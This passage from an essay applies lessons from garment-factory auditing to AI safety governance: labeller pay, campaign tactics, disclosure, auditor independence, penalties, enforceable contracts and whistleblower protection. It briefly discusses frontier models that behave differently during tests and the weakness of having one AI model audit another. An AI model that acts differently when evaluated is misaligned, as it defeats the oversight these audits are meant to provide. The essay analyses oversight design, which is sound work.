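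Piece rates make underpayment easy to hide. If a task pays 50 cents and takes three minutes, a worker can do 20 an hour and earn $10. If she also spends two minutes reading the instructions for each task, she can finish only 12 an hour and earns $6. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests that AI companies ask their suppliers whether pay calculations include this time. It's a good question, but the guidance is voluntary, and a supplier could give a misleading answer, just as some garment factories falsify time cards.

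Auditors can't visit thousands of remote labellers' homes as they would a factory, but the platform's computers record when each worker starts and finishes a task. An auditor with access to these records could check everyone's hourly pay, though they might miss the time people spend waiting for work.

The lesson that carries over most directly is about purchasing practices, which AI developers also have. A developer that sends out work irregularly leaves labellers with unpredictable incomes. Judging by the evidence from clothing, another supplier code will do little for labellers unless developers also pay enough to cover decent wages, order work more steadily and accept some liability when a contractor underpays.

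### Lessons for AI campaigners

Clothing campaigners put pressure on brands mainly through the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report that calls most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused," though some groups have recently turned to protests and hunger strikes.

*Go Mobilize?*, a 2023 study of European protests against genetically modified crops, doubts that campaigns aimed at companies could stop AI development. It argues that developers were not building their models for short-term profit, that AI has too many uses to boycott, and that many AI products were free. The argument about profit is weaker now that developers have many more paying customers to lose. But boycotts would still be difficult because companies often build AI models into other software. As Seidman points out in her study of the Sullivan Principles, shoppers find it hard to avoid a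 product that is only part of another.

*Go Mobilize?* is more hopeful that pressure could persuade companies to adopt extra safety policies. It notes that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a contract to analyse military drone video after 3,000 employees signed an open letter. Unlike Nike's critics, AI safety campaigners have many allies inside the companies they are trying to influence. *Go Mobilize?* warns that disruptive protests could alienate these allies.

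Campaigners also disagree about how to treat a company that has made a partial concession. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a forum post by someone with experience of animal welfare campaigns, criticises advertisements that quoted AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe while attacking responsible scaling policies. It argues that companies will choose silence if candour and imperfect policies bring them more criticism than silence. It prefers the approach of Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare, though the group probably didn't think the promise was enough.

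One commenter pointed out that the campaigners might think developers were already behaving badly by building something they believed could kill everyone, and that the public ought to know about the contradiction. Another wanted both more praise and more pressure, and doubted that AI leaders would go quiet and let others dominate the debate. This commenter stopped defending attacks on small improvements after the post's author replied that calling cage-free egg reforms a scam only spread the belief that they were meaningless, when the reforms cut the time hens spent suffering by nearly half.

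The clothing campaigns partly support the worry that criticism punishes companies for making concessions. Activists tended to target companies that already had social responsibility programmes, and companies they had targeted before. However, Nike became more candid after years of attacks, so criticism does not necessarily silence a company. Clothing campaigners often succeeded by holding a company to a promise it had already made. This suggests that AI campaigners would do better to criticise a developer for weakening or breaking a safety policy than for publishing an inadequate one.

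### Disclosure

Publishing factory names helped because people could use the information. Campaigners could visit an address, but they could do much less with a list of countries or a general description of a company's values. Compliance improved when Better Work's Cambodian programme named factories and their violations.

For AI, the equivalent would include test methods, results, security incidents and changes to thresholds, in enough detail for another expert to challenge the developer's conclusions. Some details would have to stay secret, such as how to build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR read one safety document unredacted and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This seems a good compromise, and clothing brands rarely offered it for their secret audits.

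However, disclosure may solve less for AI than it did for clothing. Rost compares frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, but any trained statistician could check it if it were published. A frontier model that behaves differently during a test is a harder problem, and Rost argues that even full access to its weights and training logs would not solve it. This is a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. If the hypothesis is right, publishing test results would be a little like publishing the false payroll, although the developer might not know the results were misleading.

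### Independent pay for auditors

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them instead of the brand. The experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had a much larger effect, but it changed more than who paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. At half of them, the reform assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Independent engineers also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

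Under the usual system, in which plants hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, and their plants reduced their pollution. The usual system already had sensible rules, including a ban on auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and the threat of losing accreditation, but they evidently weren't enough while plants could choose a lenient auditor.

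Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the reform contributed. The factory study and the Gujarat experiment also measured different things, so the figures of 8% and 80% are not directly comparable. Still, changing who pays the auditor will probably do much more good if somebody also checks the auditor's work.

An AI version could collect a levy from developers, assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to pay auditors, including levies, insurers and funds run by regulators, but recommend none of them because the evidence is still limited. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes, so random assignment might often select an evaluator without the right expertise.

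The shortage also makes rotation difficult. Short and colleagues advise brands to rotate a factory's auditors, because returning auditors report fewer violations. But METR's staff at Anthropic will presumably become more useful as they learn how the company works. One solution would be to keep an experienced team inside the company and have outsiders regularly check the team's conclusions.

An auditor's independence may involve more than money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also examines whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it checks. Suppose the auditor and the system each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both, but if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% will. A developer that uses one of its models to check another may therefore get much less protection than it expects, even if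 it isn't trying to hide anything.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also asks whether the audited company could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. Factories that kept two sets of payroll records fooled honest auditors this way. AI evaluators would need secure logs and would have to check that the logs were complete, because a genuine record that stops halfway through a test can mislead someone who thinks it covers the whole test.

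### Penalties

The Gap study is the best evidence that penalties work, at least when a buyer imposes them on a supplier. The closest AI equivalent might be a large customer, such as a government, that refuses to buy from a developer with a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts. However, few customers are likely to matter as much to a frontier developer as Gap did to its factories. The threat would be more credible if many customers adopted the same condition, as universities did with clothing licences.

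Otherwise the penalty has to come from the law, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation looks too low. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million by delaying a model until its safeguards were ready. If the state had a 50% chance of catching the violation, the expected fine would be $500,000, or 1% of the cost of complying. Reputational damage would add to the expected penalty, but the delay might also cost more if a competitor were willing to take the same risk.

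Larger fines would also encourage vaguer policies, so the law would have to set a minimum standard for the policies themselves. It would also need a good measurement, because under the Sullivan Principles, companies worked hard for a grade that rewarded the wrong things. If a law punished developers for crossing a numerical threshold, they might work harder on lowering the number than on making the model safer.

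### Enforceable contracts

The Accord let unions enforce a promise that two brands had allegedly neglected, and the brands paid. An AI agreement would need someone with a similar right to make a claim. Employees could negotiate the right to refuse work that violates the safety policy, or a group of customers could write the policy into their purchase contracts. Insurers could also fill this role, since they'd lose money if a developer took risks it had promised to avoid. METR's right to publish its findings is valuable, but it only lets METR report a broken promise, not enforce the promise.

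The contract would also have to define a breach clearly. A promise not to train a model until a named evaluator had confirmed certain safeguards would be much easier to enforce than a vague promise to take "appropriate" precautions. Arbitration over Bangladesh took more than a year, and a ruling might be useless if it came after the company had released the model, so an AI agreement would need a way to stop a training run while the parties argued.

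Drafting a contract before a crisis may also help. The unions behind the Accord had a draft ready when Rana Plaza collapsed and brands were under the most pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. A prepared contract might not have changed that outcome, but AI campaigners could draft one before the next incident.

### Complaints from insiders

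Workers' complaints often revealed what factory audits had missed, especially violations of union rights. The Worker Rights Consortium's method depended on interviewing workers away from managers and having enough influence over brands to act on the findings. Workers still took a risk by speaking. Kyaw San Oo had to leave Thailand after he criticised Hong Seng's unpaid leave scheme.

AI developers' employees are well placed to report a skipped test or a misleading safety claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had disclosed nothing. These ratings cover only whether outsiders can read a policy, so they don't show whether it protects the people who use it.

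Brundage and colleagues think whistleblower protections would complement audits, because companies are less likely to mislead the public if their staff can safely contradict them. The clothing cases suggest that a hotline run by the developer would not be enough, because employees need both a safe way to report problems and an outside body that can investigate without the developer choosing whom it interviews, and can get violations corrected.

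Protection would also have to cover people who work for the developer's contractors. Data labellers and other outsourced workers may see problems that the developer's own staff don't, but they are much easier to replace, as the GlobalLogic workers' experience apparently shows.
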